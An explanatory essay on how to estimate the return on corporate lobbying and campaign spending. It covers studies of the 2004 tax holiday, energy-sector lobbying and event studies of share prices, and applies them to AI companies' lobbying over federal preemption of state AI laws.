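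The report's other fields don't help much in working out how many hours anyone spent on AI. The report lists three lobbyists, all trained lawyers. One had worked for the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar, one for the Republican senator Mitch McConnell and one for the Justice Department. Their careers suggest that Microsoft wanted access to both parties.

Counting the whole fee overstates spending on AI in nearly every filing, so the errors don't cancel out when thousands of filings are added up. A researcher can instead publish a low series, which includes only the reports in which AI is the sole subject, and a high series, which includes every report that mentions AI. If both rise at a similar pace, the trend is more believable than either total.

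### When money changes channel

When a company spends less on one kind of political activity, it may have moved the money to another. Fremeth and colleagues looked for such shifts among companies whose PACs reached the legal limit on gifts, which was $10,000 per candidate over an election cycle. They used records of S&P 500 companies from 1992 to 2008, with lobbying data from 2000. Companies at the limit spent between $549,000 and $1.6 million more on lobbying per cycle than companies whose PACs gave slightly less. Chief executives' personal gifts also rose when their company's PAC reached the limit.

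The size of that jump is a reason for caution. Companies in the sample that lobbied spent $2.9 million on average, so the estimate equals 19 to 55 percent of that average, and it is hard to see how a $10,000 cap on gifts could push that much money into lobbying. Companies choose whether to give the maximum, and those that do may have more at stake that year. Advertising, research spending and dividends did not jump at the limit. That makes it less likely that companies at the limit spend more on everything, but it can't rule out a political reason for both the gift and the lobbying.

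Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026), however, compared 836 companies in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S* and found that those that lobby more also tend to give more in campaign contributions. This is compatible with the previous finding, because companies with a lot to gain from politics use every channel, and when a rule blocks one they put more into another. Votes can also replace money. Bombardini and Trebbi give the example of Walmart, which gives very little to members of Congress from Arkansas, where it has its headquarters, because so many of their voters depend on the company.

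Publicity can also reduce corporate giving temporarily. In *The Price of Political Ties*, Baldwin, Iwasaki and colleagues (2026) studied corporate PAC gifts to House candidates from 2000 to 2024. They used fatal school shootings as events that suddenly made it embarrassing to fund opponents of gun control, and compared the change in gifts after a shooting with gifts to candidates not yet affected by one. After a shooting in a competitive district, gifts to Republicans fell by 70.3 percent, then returned to normal within nine months. The fall was 60.9 percent in safe Democratic districts, and there was none in safe Republican districts. Democrats did not receive the withdrawn money, and companies that sell to consumers cut their gifts more.

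AI companies face similar pressure. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC backed them. A rival super PAC commissioned the poll, so the true share may be lower. If AI companies behave like the companies in Baldwin and colleagues' study, a record that covers only a few months of bad publicity will understate their usual giving, so the record should cover at least one full two-year cycle. Baldwin and colleagues followed only PAC gifts, so their results can't show whether companies moved money to non-profits that hide their donors.

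### Adding the channels together

Because money moves between channels, the total that Bombardini and Trebbi compiled for 716 companies, which they call a "political footprint", is a useful check on any single channel. All the companies had been in the S&P 500 at some point since 2000. The five components, from largest to smallest as a share of revenue, are these:

| Component | How they measured it |
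|---|---|
| Employees' votes | Estimated US staff, times $145.60 per worker |
| Lobbying | Reported spending, at face value |
| Political charity | 14.3 percent of grants by company foundations |
| Ties to agencies | Senior hires from federal agencies, valued by the extra contracts they brought |
| Campaign gifts | Gifts from the PAC, the staff and the company itself |

The 14.3 percent for charity is the sum of two earlier estimates. About 6.3 percent of corporate giving follows the committee assignments of the local member of Congress, and 8 percent of foundation grants go to non-profits that comment on the same federal rules as the donor. The footprint leaves out staff gifts to the company's own PAC, since the PAC's gifts already include them. It also leaves out untraceable gifts to non-profits, as well as public advocacy campaigns and fake grassroots groups, because the authors could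 find no systematic data on these last two.

The median footprint was $2.6 million, well below the $7 million average, because a few large companies pull the average up. On average, the footprint was 0.05 percent of revenue, far less than the 5 to 10 percent that such companies typically spend on research or marketing. Some spenders far exceed these averages. Elon Musk, for example, spent about $288 million on the 2024 elections, or about 0.25 percent of the combined revenue of Tesla and SpaceX, five times the average share.

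Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). At the S&P 500 average of 0.05 percent of revenue, its footprint for the quarter would be $8.5 million. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent less than that on lobbying, so Anthropic's lobbying was well below the average footprint. If Anthropic spent $1.97 million on lobbying, as in the second quarter, that would be about 0.012 percent of its revenue.

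Lobbying is only one of the footprint's five components, however, and the largest, employees' votes, adds little for a company with high revenue and few workers. Anthropic gave millions to the non-profit associated with Public First, possibly more than it spent on lobbying in a whole quarter, but these gifts appear in neither its lobbying reports nor the footprint. Because the footprint is a share of revenue, a company that doubles its revenue has to double its political spending to keep the same footprint. A young AI company can therefore spend much more on politics each year while its footprint shrinks.

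## Working out a rate of return

A rate of return is the gain that the spending caused, minus the cost of the spending, divided by that cost. Spending records show the cost, at least roughly. The gain must be money that a particular company received and would not have received without the spending.

### Putting a price on the gain

Many of the things companies lobby for have a price, but the obvious figure is usually too big.

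| Outcome | What to count | Figure that overstates it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax saved | Tax the company would otherwise have paid | Tax it could have put off anyway |
| Contract won | Profit on the contract | The contract's face value |
| Licence granted | Profit on the extra or earlier sales | All sales under the licence |
| Compliance cost avoided | Cost under the old rule minus cost under the new one | The whole cost of the old rule |
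| Higher company value | The rise in share value that the decision caused | The whole rise in the share price |

Using revenue instead of profit can make a loss look like a gain. Birch, one of the hypothetical AI companies above, spent $2 million on lobbying and won $30 million of contracts. Even if the lobbying was responsible for all of those contracts, Birch would have earned only $1.5 million from them at a 5 percent profit margin, $500,000 less than it spent.

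A company's gain is much harder to estimate when a bill never comes to a vote. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) tracked 538 energy proposals in the US Congress of 2007–2008, and about 72 percent of them never reached the floor of either chamber. Companies that opposed those proposals got what they wanted, but most of the proposals would probably have died anyway. Estimating the gain from blocking a bill requires knowing its chance of passing, which nobody publishes. If a bill would cost a company $1 billion and has a 5 percent chance of passing, blocking it is worth at most $50 million.

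The researcher also has to track individual provisions rather than whole bills. In Kang's data, a solar tax credit failed as part of an energy bill, then became law as part of the 2008 bailout of the financial industry. A researcher who tracked only the energy bill would have recorded a defeat for the solar lobby.

### The formula and the break-even point

Lobbying buys a better chance of an outcome, so the gain is an expected value:

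expected gain = change in the probability of the outcome × value of the outcome to the company

rate of return = (expected gain − cost) ÷ cost

Lobbying for a law breaks even when it raises the law's chances of passing by the cost of the lobbying divided by the value of the law. Suppose a federal law blocking state AI laws were worth $10 billion to the AI industry, roughly the present value of saving $1.4 billion a year for ten years at a 7 percent discount rate. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, by Bloomberg Government's count. That lobbying would break even if it raised the law's chances by 1.3 percentage points ($130 million divided by $10 billion), say from 20 percent to 21.3 percent. If it raised them by 5 points, the expected gain would be $500 million and the return 285 percent.

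The $10 billion is only an illustration, and the result is very sensitive to it. The result is just as sensitive to the cost, which could be as high as $1 billion if it includes all the work of every lobbyist who mentions AI.

| Value of the law to the industry | Rise in its chances needed to repay $130 million | Rise needed to repay $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 13 points | 100 points |
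| $5 billion | 2.6 points | 20 points |
| $10 billion | 1.3 points | 10 points |
| $50 billion | 0.26 points | 2 points |
| $100 billion | 0.13 points | 1 point |

No survey of outcomes could detect a change of 1.3 percentage points. Congress decides on preemption only a handful of times, and each decision shows only whether the law passed. Pooling many proposals doesn't help much. Suppose 8.4 percent of proposals become law without lobbying, the share of energy proposals in Kang's data that passed, and 9.7 percent become law with it. A researcher would need about 7,600 proposals that companies lobbied for and 7,600 that they didn't, assigned at random, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level. Kang found 538 energy proposals in two years, and companies chose which ones to lobby on.

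A researcher can work out how large an effect lobbying would need to have to be profitable, but not whether the effect was that large. Some of the best-known estimates of returns depend on an unstated assumption about how much lobbying changed the probability of a policy outcome.

### The 22,000 percent return

The most famous estimate comes from a tax holiday. American companies owed 35 percent tax on foreign profits, but only when they brought the money home. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 let them bring it home once at a rate of at most 5.25 percent. The gain was unusually easy to see because companies disclosed the amounts in audited accounts.

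Alexander, Mazza and Scholz (2009), in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, took the amounts from those accounts and collected the lobbying figures by hand. They had usable figures for 476 companies, which brought home $298 billion. Of these, 93 had lobbied for the lower rate. They spent $282.7 million on lobbying and saved $62.5 billion in tax, or about $221 for every dollar spent. Subtracting that dollar leaves a return of 22,000 percent. The blogger mjperry (2009) quoted the totals from the paper's introduction in *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%*.

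That is the correct return only if the holiday had no chance without the lobbying and was certain to pass with it. It seems to have had some chance without it. *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004* (Chen, Gunny and Ramanna, 2014) reports that the World Trade Organization had ruled an American export subsidy illegal, and that the European Union began to impose tariffs in March 2004. Repealing the subsidy would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and by that summer Congress was ready to pass some kind of corporate tax relief. Exporters without large profits abroad lobbied for a different tax break and got that too.

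If the lobbying raised the tax holiday's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, the expected gain was $6.25 billion and the return was about 2,100 percent. An increase of less than half a percentage point would have been enough to break even. The lobbying was therefore very likely a good investment for the 93 companies as a group, but the 22,000 percent figure is an upper limit on the return rather than an estimate of it.

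Even the ceiling is too high, because the $62.5 billion saving is measured against a tax that companies could postpone for as long as they left the money abroad. Without the holiday, many of them would have left it there and paid nothing that year. They gained the use of their cash at home after paying a low tax, which is worth less than the 29.75 cents per dollar used in the calculation.

Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Why do firms lobby?* (2009), that the direct benefit of lobbying is usually impossible to estimate, so nobody knows whether such a return is normal.

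### Average and marginal returns

The $221 is an average return, the total gain divided by the total cost. A company deciding whether to spend another dollar needs the marginal return, which is what the next dollar would bring in. The two can be very different, since the first few meetings with a senator's staff probably matter more than the fiftieth.

Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the marginal return on lobbying for the same tax holiday. Companies with more profit abroad had more reason to lobby, so a simple comparison would attribute to lobbying differences that already existed. The researchers needed a factor that affected how much a company lobbied but not how much money it had to bring home. They chose the ideology of the member of Congress who had historically received the most PAC money from the company, reasoning that a company with a conservative ally needs to lobby less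 for a tax cut. They used that ideology and other company characteristics to predict how much each company's political spending rose between the 2001–2002 and 2003–2004 Congresses. Then they tested whether companies with a larger predicted rise brought more money home.

Chen and colleagues estimated that, for the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings. They designed their method to give an upper bound, but their estimate is still about a seventh of the average that Alexander and colleagues found.

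Even $32 is hard to interpret. Every company with foreign profits could use the holiday, so lobbying harder did not obviously give a company the right to bring more home. It seems more likely that companies with more money abroad lobbied more, and that using an ally's ideology in the estimate doesn't fully remove this link. Drug companies, for example, might favour conservative members and also hold unusually large profits abroad.

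Gains that go to one recipient are easier to study. An earmark is a sum that Congress sets aside for a named recipient, so a rival that didn't lobby gets none of it. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying*, by de Figueiredo and Silverman, estimates what universities gained by lobbying for earmarks. Universities with no senator or House member on an appropriations committee, which controls the spending, gained about nothing. Those with a senator on the Senate committee got $11 to $17 for each dollar spent on lobbying, and those with a member on the House committee got $20 to $36. The data were also consistent with a marginal return of one dollar per dollar, which would mean these universities had no reason to lobby more. This explains part of Tullock's puzzle, because a high average return does not mean that companies would gain by lobbying more.

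Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, looked for a marginal return on lobbying across all US companies with public accounts. Companies that lobbied more in one year paid a lower effective tax rate (tax as a share of profit) in the next. According to the abstract, a 1 percent rise in lobbying spending went with a fall in that rate of 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points for the average company that lobbies. Sonecon's *Political Contributions and Their Effect on Shareholders* (2012) restates the result as $6 to $20 of tax benefit per extra dollar spent on lobbying.

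These two versions are inconsistent. If a company with $1 billion of profit spends $1 million on lobbying, raising that spending by 1 percent costs $10,000, and cutting its tax rate by half a point saves $5 million. That is a return of $500 per dollar, not $6. Taken literally, the abstract also implies that a company could eliminate a 35 percent tax rate by raising its lobbying budget by at most 70 percent. The dollar figures are far more believable, and the percentage figure is probably about 100 times too large, perhaps because of a unit conversion error.

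Comparing one year's lobbying with the next year's tax rate rules out that the lower rate came first. But a company may lobby because it is about to make a large investment that will cut its tax bill anyway, so some of the $6 to $20 may come from the investment rather than the lobbying.

### A tiny effect with a large return

Kang's energy study is the most direct attempt to estimate how much lobbying changes a proposal's chance of becoming law. Lobbyists concentrate on proposals that have a chance, so raw passage rates exaggerate the effect of lobbying. Of the proposals that all four energy lobbies (coal, oil and gas, nuclear, and renewables) worked on, 22.9 percent became law, compared with 0.6 percent of the rest.

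To separate the two, Kang built a model in which each lobby decides whether to work on a proposal and how much to spend. The lobbying reports show which bills each lobby worked on and its total spending, but not how it divided the money. Kang filled this gap by assuming that each lobby spends on a proposal until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected gain. For a lobby that supports a proposal when nobody else is active, the chance of passage is

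p = (π + βs^γ) ÷ (1 + βs^γ)

where π is the chance without lobbying, s is the spending, β is how effective the money is, and γ is how slowly its effect tails off. Kang estimated γ at about 0.29, so each extra dollar buys much less than the one before it.

On average, lobbying changed a proposal's chances by 0.054 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.021 to 0.415. Yet the average return was between 137 and 152 percent, because the average proposal was worth between $522 million and $824 million to a lobby. The coal lobby, for example, spent an average of $291,588 per proposal it worked on.

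Kang's estimates for a lone supporter show how average and marginal returns differ. The table applies them to a proposal worth $800 million that would have had no chance without lobbying.

| Spending | Rise in chances | Expected gain | Average gain per dollar | Gain per dollar added since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.005 points | $40,000 | $40 | $40 |
| $66,000 | 0.017 points | $136,000 | $2.06 | $1.48 |
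| $3 million | 0.050 points | $400,000 | $0.13 | $0.09 |

A lobby that spent $66,000 would double its money, while one that spent $3 million would lose most of it.

The high return comes from the estimated curve and the assumption that lobbies spend sensibly, not from any observed profit. If each lobby spends until the last dollar brings in one dollar, the formula implies that its total expected gain is about 1/γ times its spending, or $3.50 per dollar, whatever the proposal is worth. Kang's published returns are lower mainly because they subtract a fixed cost for taking up each proposal. Kang got similar results with a different curve and other assumptions, but the model would still show a healthy return for a lobby that wastes money.

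Spending was more effective against a proposal than for one. Spending $3 million to oppose a proposal that was otherwise certain to pass cut its chances by 1.2 points, more than 20 times the effect of spending the same sum to support one that was otherwise certain to fail. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* describes a study of the 2009 American climate bill, which also found that lobbying was more effective when it came from companies that expected to lose from the bill. If AI is similar, companies get more for their money when they fight a state AI bill than when they ask Congress to pass a preemption law. Kang warns, however, that the gap may disappear with a different curve.

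The model also covers only lobbying that happens after someone introduces a proposal. It leaves out lobbying that gets a proposal introduced or keeps it from being introduced, so these numbers can't show what would happen if Congress banned lobbying.

### Counting only the winners

Researchers study the 2004 tax holiday because it passed and left good records, but choosing it for those reasons makes its return unrepresentative. Suppose a company spends $1 million lobbying for each of 12 provisions, each worth $50 million to it, and one becomes law. Dividing the $50 million gain by the $1 million spent on that provision gives a return of $50 per dollar. Dividing it by the $12 million spent on all of them gives about $4. If the provision would have passed anyway, the gain from lobbying is zero.

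Analysts make the same mistake when they add up everything at stake. In *Lobbying can have a small effect on policy enactment* (2015), a summary for general readers, Kang notes that the energy proposals were together worth more than $400 billion to the big oil companies, which spent $160 million. Dividing the total value by the spending gives more than $2,500 per dollar, but most of those proposals failed.

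Studies that include all companies, not just those with successful campaigns, sometimes find no gain. Hadani and Schuler (2013), whose work is summarised in *Is Lobbying Valuable?*, followed 1,114 large listed US companies from 1998 to 2008 and found that those that spent more on politics had a lower market value. This doesn't prove the spending was wasted, since struggling companies may turn to Washington for help.

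### Shared gains and free riders

The 383 companies in the tax-holiday data that did not lobby for the holiday brought home about $90 billion. At the same rate of saving, they avoided about $27 billion in tax, and their return on lobbying was infinite because they spent nothing on it. This free riding changes how much any one company should be willing to spend on lobbying.

Suppose one AI company would receive a fifth of the $10 billion from preemption. If it paid the whole $130 million itself, the lobbying would have to raise the law's chances by 6.5 points for the company to break even, compared with 1.3 points for the industry as a whole. The company would also stop spending once its last dollar earned it only one dollar, even though that dollar earned the industry five. The industry would then spend less than would benefit it most, and a researcher would measure its marginal return as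 $5 per dollar even if no one had made a mistake.

Companies deal with free riding partly by lobbying together. De Figueiredo and Richter (2013), in *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying*, report that only about 10 percent of listed US companies lobby on their own behalf, and most small interests rely on trade associations. The fees a company pays to those associations don't appear as its own lobbying, so its return can look high because part of the cost is missing. Kang avoided the problem by treating each energy sector as a single player, which assumes that its members don't free ride on each other.

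### CCIA's $600 billion

The largest number in the preemption debate comes from *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), which the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) published while Congress was considering whether to block state AI laws. CCIA is a trade association that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. The $600 billion is the amount CCIA expects the federal government to save through 2035, not what the industry would gain, so it can't be used to calculate the return on the industry's lobbying. If it were, $130 million of spending would break even by raising the chance of preemption by about 0.02 percentage points, and almost any lobbying would look profitable.

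The first of the estimate's two parts is $39 billion from cheaper contractors. CCIA assumes that AI makes workers 15 percent more productive and that preemption raises adoption by 20 percent. It multiplies the two to get a 3 percent saving on the government's spending on professional services, which is about $1.3 trillion over ten years.

The other $561 billion is tax revenue. CCIA takes a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. It then counts 17.3 percent of each year's extra output, the government's usual share, as tax revenue. But the forecast is about AI, not preemption, so by crediting the whole increase to preemption, CCIA in effect assumes that AI would add nothing to the economy if states kept their AI laws.

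That also contradicts the first part of the estimate, in which preemption raises adoption by only 20 percent. If preemption also raised AI's contribution to the whole economy by 20 percent, it would account for one-sixth of that contribution, and the extra tax revenue would be about $94 billion instead of $561 billion. The 20 percent is itself an assumption, and CCIA gives no evidence for it.

Six months earlier, CCIA had put the saving at up to $269 billion in *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025). In the later version, the contractor saving fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because CCIA lowered its productivity figure from 25 to 15 percent. The tax revenue rose from $204 billion to $561 billion. The earlier version had assumed that faster growth would add a flat $120 billion a year to output, while the later one assumed that the extra output would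 grow to $659 billion a year by 2035.

To estimate the industry's gain, a researcher would list the state laws that bind AI companies, estimate what each company spends to comply and what sales it loses, and subtract the cost of the federal rules that would replace those laws. The result depends on the exact text of the federal rules. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the largest AI models, would originally have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On November 19, 2026, one of its sponsors released a summary of a new version that leaves stricter state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A company that already has to meet the strictest state's rules would save little under that version, however much it had spent lobbying for the bill.

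## Reading gains from share prices

When a company's shares trade on a stock exchange, a researcher can estimate what a political decision is worth to the company without listing every contract, tax and sale the decision affects. Investors value a company by what they expect it to earn, so news that will raise its profits should raise its share price. An event study measures the part of the rise that the movement of the whole market does not explain. Researchers have applied the method to elections, court rulings and the appointment of well-connected directors. It estimates what an outcome is worth to a company but not how much the company's spending changed the chances of that outcome, so it supplies only one of the two terms in the expected-gain formula above.

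### The calculation

The researcher first identifies when investors learned the news, which is often before the official date. In 1975 Sun Oil asked the FEC how widely its new PAC could seek contributions. The ruling was dated November 24, but the FEC issued it on November 18. The New York Times had reported on October 14 that the Justice Department favoured corporate giving, according to Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda's *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions* (2004). If news breaks while the market is closed, the researcher uses the next trading day.

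The next step is to estimate how the share normally moves. The market model is a straight line fitted to daily returns from before the event:

return on the share = α + β × return on the market + noise

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average daily drift when the market is flat. Aktuğ and Torul (2026), in *Political Capital*, fitted the line to the 120 trading days before their event. The abnormal return is what remains after subtracting the predicted return:

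abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × return on the market)

Suppose Alder, one of the hypothetical AI companies above, is worth $1 trillion, with an α of 0.05 percent and a β of 1.4. On the day Congress passes a preemption law, the market rises 0.5 percent, so the model predicts a rise of 0.75 percent for Alder. The shares actually rise 2.75 percent, so the abnormal return is 2 percent, or $20 billion.

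Some investors hear early and others react late, so researchers usually add up the abnormal returns over several days. If Alder's abnormal returns were −0.3 percent the day before the vote, 2 percent on the day and 0.4 percent the day after, its cumulative abnormal return would be 2.1 percent. A longer window captures more of the reaction but also includes more unrelated news.

Alder lobbied for the law, so the researcher compares it with Cedar, a similar company that spent nothing. If Cedar had a cumulative abnormal return of 1.6 percent, Alder gained only half a percentage point more, or $5 billion. That difference could reflect something Alder won for itself, such as a clause that suits its products. But if Alder's lobbying got the law passed, the comparison leaves out most of what Alder achieved, because Cedar's gain came from the same lobbying.

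Finally, the researcher tests whether noise alone could have produced the result. If Alder's daily abnormal returns had a standard deviation of 2 percent before the event, its 2 percent rise is one standard deviation, below the roughly 1.96 needed for significance at the 5 percent level. Noise grows with the square root of the number of days, so the three-day total of 2.1 percent is only 0.6 standard deviations. Share prices have more extreme days than a bell curve implies, so the researcher also counts how many of the 120 earlier days had an abnormal return at least as large as the event day's. If more than six did, the event day was not unusual.

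### When investors see it coming

Share prices react only to surprises. If investors gave a decision the probability p before it happened, the price already included that share of its value, and the announcement adds only the rest:

change in price = (1 − p) × full value

Suppose the preemption law is worth $40 billion to Alder and investors think it is 90 percent likely to pass. Alder's market value then rises by only $4 billion if the law passes but falls by $36 billion if it fails, so the defeat of a widely expected law is far easier to detect in share prices than its passage.

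Dividing the observed change in market value by (1 − p), where p is the probability investors had already given the outcome, recovers the outcome's full value. When p is close to 1, a small error in it changes the estimate a lot. A $4 billion rise implies a full value of $40 billion if p was 90 percent and $80 billion if it was 95 percent.

Researchers therefore look for events that nobody could predict, such as the death of Senator Henry Jackson in 1983. Ansolabehere and colleagues used the Supreme Court's decision in December 2003 to uphold a ban on "soft money", the unlimited gifts companies had been making to political parties. About 130 students at the University of North Carolina had bet on whether another part of the same law would survive, and the final prices implied a chance close to 50%. Ansolabehere and Snyder had worked as consultants on opposite sides of the case, and both had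 expected the law's opponents to win. At least half of the ban's effect on share prices should therefore have appeared when the Court ruled.

### How large a gain has to be

A standard deviation of 2 percent in daily returns is realistic for a large company. The 71 companies that Aktuğ and Torul studied averaged 1.94 percent, before subtracting the market's movement. At 2 percent, one company's one-day abnormal return must exceed about 3.9 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $39 billion. A true gain of that size would be significant only about half the time, and the gain would have to be about $56 billion to have an 80 percent chance.

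Averaging over more companies lowers the threshold, but only as far as their noise is independent. If ρ is the correlation between any two companies' abnormal returns, the standard deviation of the average of N companies is

2% × √(1/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρ)

The table shows the smallest significant abnormal return for several designs. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption.

| Design | Smallest significant move | For a company worth $1 trillion |
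|---|---|---|
| One company, one day | 3.9% | $39 billion |
| One company, three days | 6.8% | $68 billion |
| Ten companies, independent noise | 1.2% | $12 billion |
| Ten companies, correlation of 0.5 | 2.9% | $29 billion |
| Five active against five inactive companies, correlation of 0.5 | 1.8% | $18 billion |

With a correlation of 0.5, the threshold never falls below 2.8 percent, no matter how many companies the researcher adds. Comparing active with inactive companies works better because movements common to both groups cancel out, but the comparison also cancels out any gain that both groups share.

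AI shares move together. On August 27, 2026, Nvidia rose 8.74 percent after reporting its results, and the technology sector of the S&P 500 rose 3.4 percent while the other ten sectors fell, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks climb after strong Nvidia earnings* (2026). The index as a whole gained 0.72 percent. A market model with a β of 1.5 would have predicted a rise of about 1.1 percent for a typical technology share, which leaves an abnormal return of 2.3 percent on a day when the main news was one company's earnings. Adding a technology index to the model would remove such movements, but it would also remove the effect of any policy that helps the whole sector.

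Most plausible gains from lobbying are far below these thresholds. If preemption were worth $10 billion to the industry and Alder received a fifth of it, the law's surprise passage would raise Alder's value by 0.2 percent. Detecting a rise that small would take about 380 companies whose share prices have independent noise. The $39 billion threshold is about 1,500 times what Meta spent on federal lobbying in 2025. An event study of one such company can detect only enormous returns on lobbying, so finding no effect is weak evidence against ordinary ones.

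### Campaign finance rulings barely moved share prices

Ansolabehere and colleagues reasoned that if donations earned very high returns, a law permitting donations should raise donors' share prices and a ban should lower them. They followed about 450 companies from the Fortune 500 between 1970 and 2003. They added a term to the market model for each type of donor around each event, so that its coefficient gave that group's abnormal return. Their main window ran from the day before an event to the day after.

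Shares of companies that had a PAC by 1978 did better than those of other companies on only two of 13 dates studied between 1971 and 1976, when Congress, the courts and the FEC created the modern PAC. They never did better by more than 0.2 percentage points, and no difference was significant at the 5 percent level. Sun Oil's own shares fell 0.9 percent relative to the market around the October report and rose 0.3 percent around the ruling, but neither change was significant.

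Investors in the 1970s may not have known which companies would start giving. Studying a ban avoids that problem because the donors are already on record. Soft-money donations totaled about $300 million in 2000, and the researchers expected the ban on them to cut large donors' value by 1 to 5 percent if their returns on donations had been exceptionally high. When the Supreme Court upheld the ban, companies that had given at least $250,000 between 1997 and 2000 had an abnormal return of +0.13 percent, with a standard error of 0.23, compared with −0.42 percent for companies that had given little or nothing.

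This is good evidence against returns of $1,000 per dollar given, but it does not rule out smaller returns that would still be very high. Companies that gave no soft money had no obvious reason to lose value, yet their share prices fell by a statistically significant amount. That suggests the standard errors are too small, and that the study could not distinguish a 0.4 percent loss from noise. For a company worth $20 billion, 0.4 percent is $80 million, or $160 million after correcting for 50–50 odds. The large donors gave about $270,000 a year on average, and a permanent stream of such gifts is worth about $3.9 million at a 7 percent discount rate. The study could therefore have missed a gain of about $40 for every dollar given.

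The researchers also studied four more events in California, where voters twice imposed limits on contributions and courts twice struck them down. They compared the state's banks and utilities with similar companies elsewhere. Shares moved in the expected direction only once, when voters approved limits in 1996 and the Californian companies fell by half a percent.

Investors may also have expected companies to send the money through another channel, as companies whose PACs hit the legal limit seem to do. In that case, the share price reaction to a ban measures only how much better the banned channel was than the next best one.

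### Changes of power moved them a lot

Event studies of changes in who holds office give much larger estimates. In 2001 Senator James Jeffords left the Republican Party, which gave the Democrats control of an evenly divided Senate. According to Aktuğ and Torul, Seema Jayachandran found in 2006 that companies then lost 0.8 percent of their market value for every $250,000 they had given to Republicans. A $20 billion company that had given $250,000 would have lost $160 million, or $640 per dollar given.

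In *How CEO donations drive stock prices*, Koch and Schiereck (2025) studied the companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, after Trump won the 2024 election. Five days later, companies with Republican-leaning chief executives had cumulative abnormal returns 3.5 percentage points higher than companies with Democratic-leaning ones. Returns were higher when executives donated more and when a larger share of their donations went to Republicans.

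Aktuğ and Torul used betting odds to measure the surprise directly. They took Trump's chances of winning from the prediction market Polymarket every five minutes in 2024 and matched them to the share prices of 71 companies. They classed each company as Republican or Democratic by where most of its contributions went. In the daily data, a rise of one percentage point in Trump's chances opened a gap of up to 0.25 percent between the two groups' share prices.

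Their clearest test used the attempt on Trump's life on Saturday, July 13, 2024, which raised his odds of winning the election from 62.5 to about 70 percent before markets reopened. On Monday the Republican group had an abnormal return of about +0.6 percent and the Democratic group about −0.6 percent, a gap of 1.2 percentage points with a t-statistic of 2.64. The attempt had nothing to do with any company's business, so it provides better evidence than a correlation over the whole year. But treating the noise of all 70 companies in the test as independent also gives a t-statistic of roughly 2.6. If oil shares move together and technology shares move together, the true t-statistic is lower.

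The evidence on timing is weaker. In the five-minute data, the gap became significant after 50 to 100 minutes and was only about 0.05 percent after two and a half hours. The hourly gap was significant only at the 68 percent level, which noise alone would reach about one time in three. The daily gap took 15 to 20 trading days to become significant. Aktuğ and Torul attribute the delay to investors adjusting their holdings slowly, but a reaction this slow is hard to distinguish from other trends that favoured one group of companies.

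The estimates for 2024 are easier to compare per percentage point of probability. The daily data give up to 0.25 percent per point, and the July event gives 0.16 percent. Trump's odds were about 70 percent the day before the election, so his win raised the probability by about 30 points. The gap that Koch and Schiereck found therefore comes to about 0.12 percent per point. The estimates cover different companies and use different measures of partisanship, so they need not match, but they are of the same order of magnitude.

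### Why the results disagree

The campaign finance rulings changed whether companies could give, while Jeffords's switch and the 2024 election changed which party held power. A company can be worth more under Republicans even if its donations gained it nothing, and in that case a ban on donations costs it nothing. The near-zero result and the $640 per dollar can therefore both be right, but the $640 doesn't measure the return on giving.

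The most obvious reason donors might gain anyway is their industry. In Aktuğ and Torul's sample, six of the seven energy companies lean Republican and 15 of the 17 technology companies lean Democratic. Investors may have expected Trump to help oil producers whatever they had given him. Suppose 60 of 100 Republican-leaning companies, but only 20 of 100 Democratic-leaning ones, are in industries whose shares rise 4 percent after a Republican win, and the other companies' shares do not move. The Republican group then gains 2.4 percent and the Democratic group 0.8 percent, a gap of 1.6 points, although no company earned anything from its gifts.

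Aktuğ and Torul's checks don't settle whether donations or industry explain the gap. The gap survived when they dropped each of ten sectors in turn, so no single industry produced it, but several together could have, such as oil, tobacco and freight. It disappeared when they assigned companies to parties at random, which shows that it was not chance. However, random assignment breaks the link with industry as well as the link with donations. They also found a larger gap between companies that gave everything to one party than between companies that leaned one way. Industry could also explain this, because many of the most Republican donors are oil, gas and tobacco companies.

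A better test would compare companies within one industry, or compare donors to candidates who narrowly won with donors to those who narrowly lost. Chief executives' donations suit the within-industry comparison because two executives in the same business can support different parties.

An AI company's party label can also go out of date. Aktuğ and Torul class Meta as Democratic because only 17 percent of its contributions from 2020 to 2024 went to Republicans. But according to Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was a vocal supporter of Trump by May 2026. Using the old label in 2026 would probably put Meta in the wrong group.

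### The executive order that Trump called off

On Thursday, May 21, 2026, Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in front of invited technology executives. It would have let developers submit their most advanced models to national security agencies for testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary testing, and many people in Washington thought the order was settled, Kahn reported.

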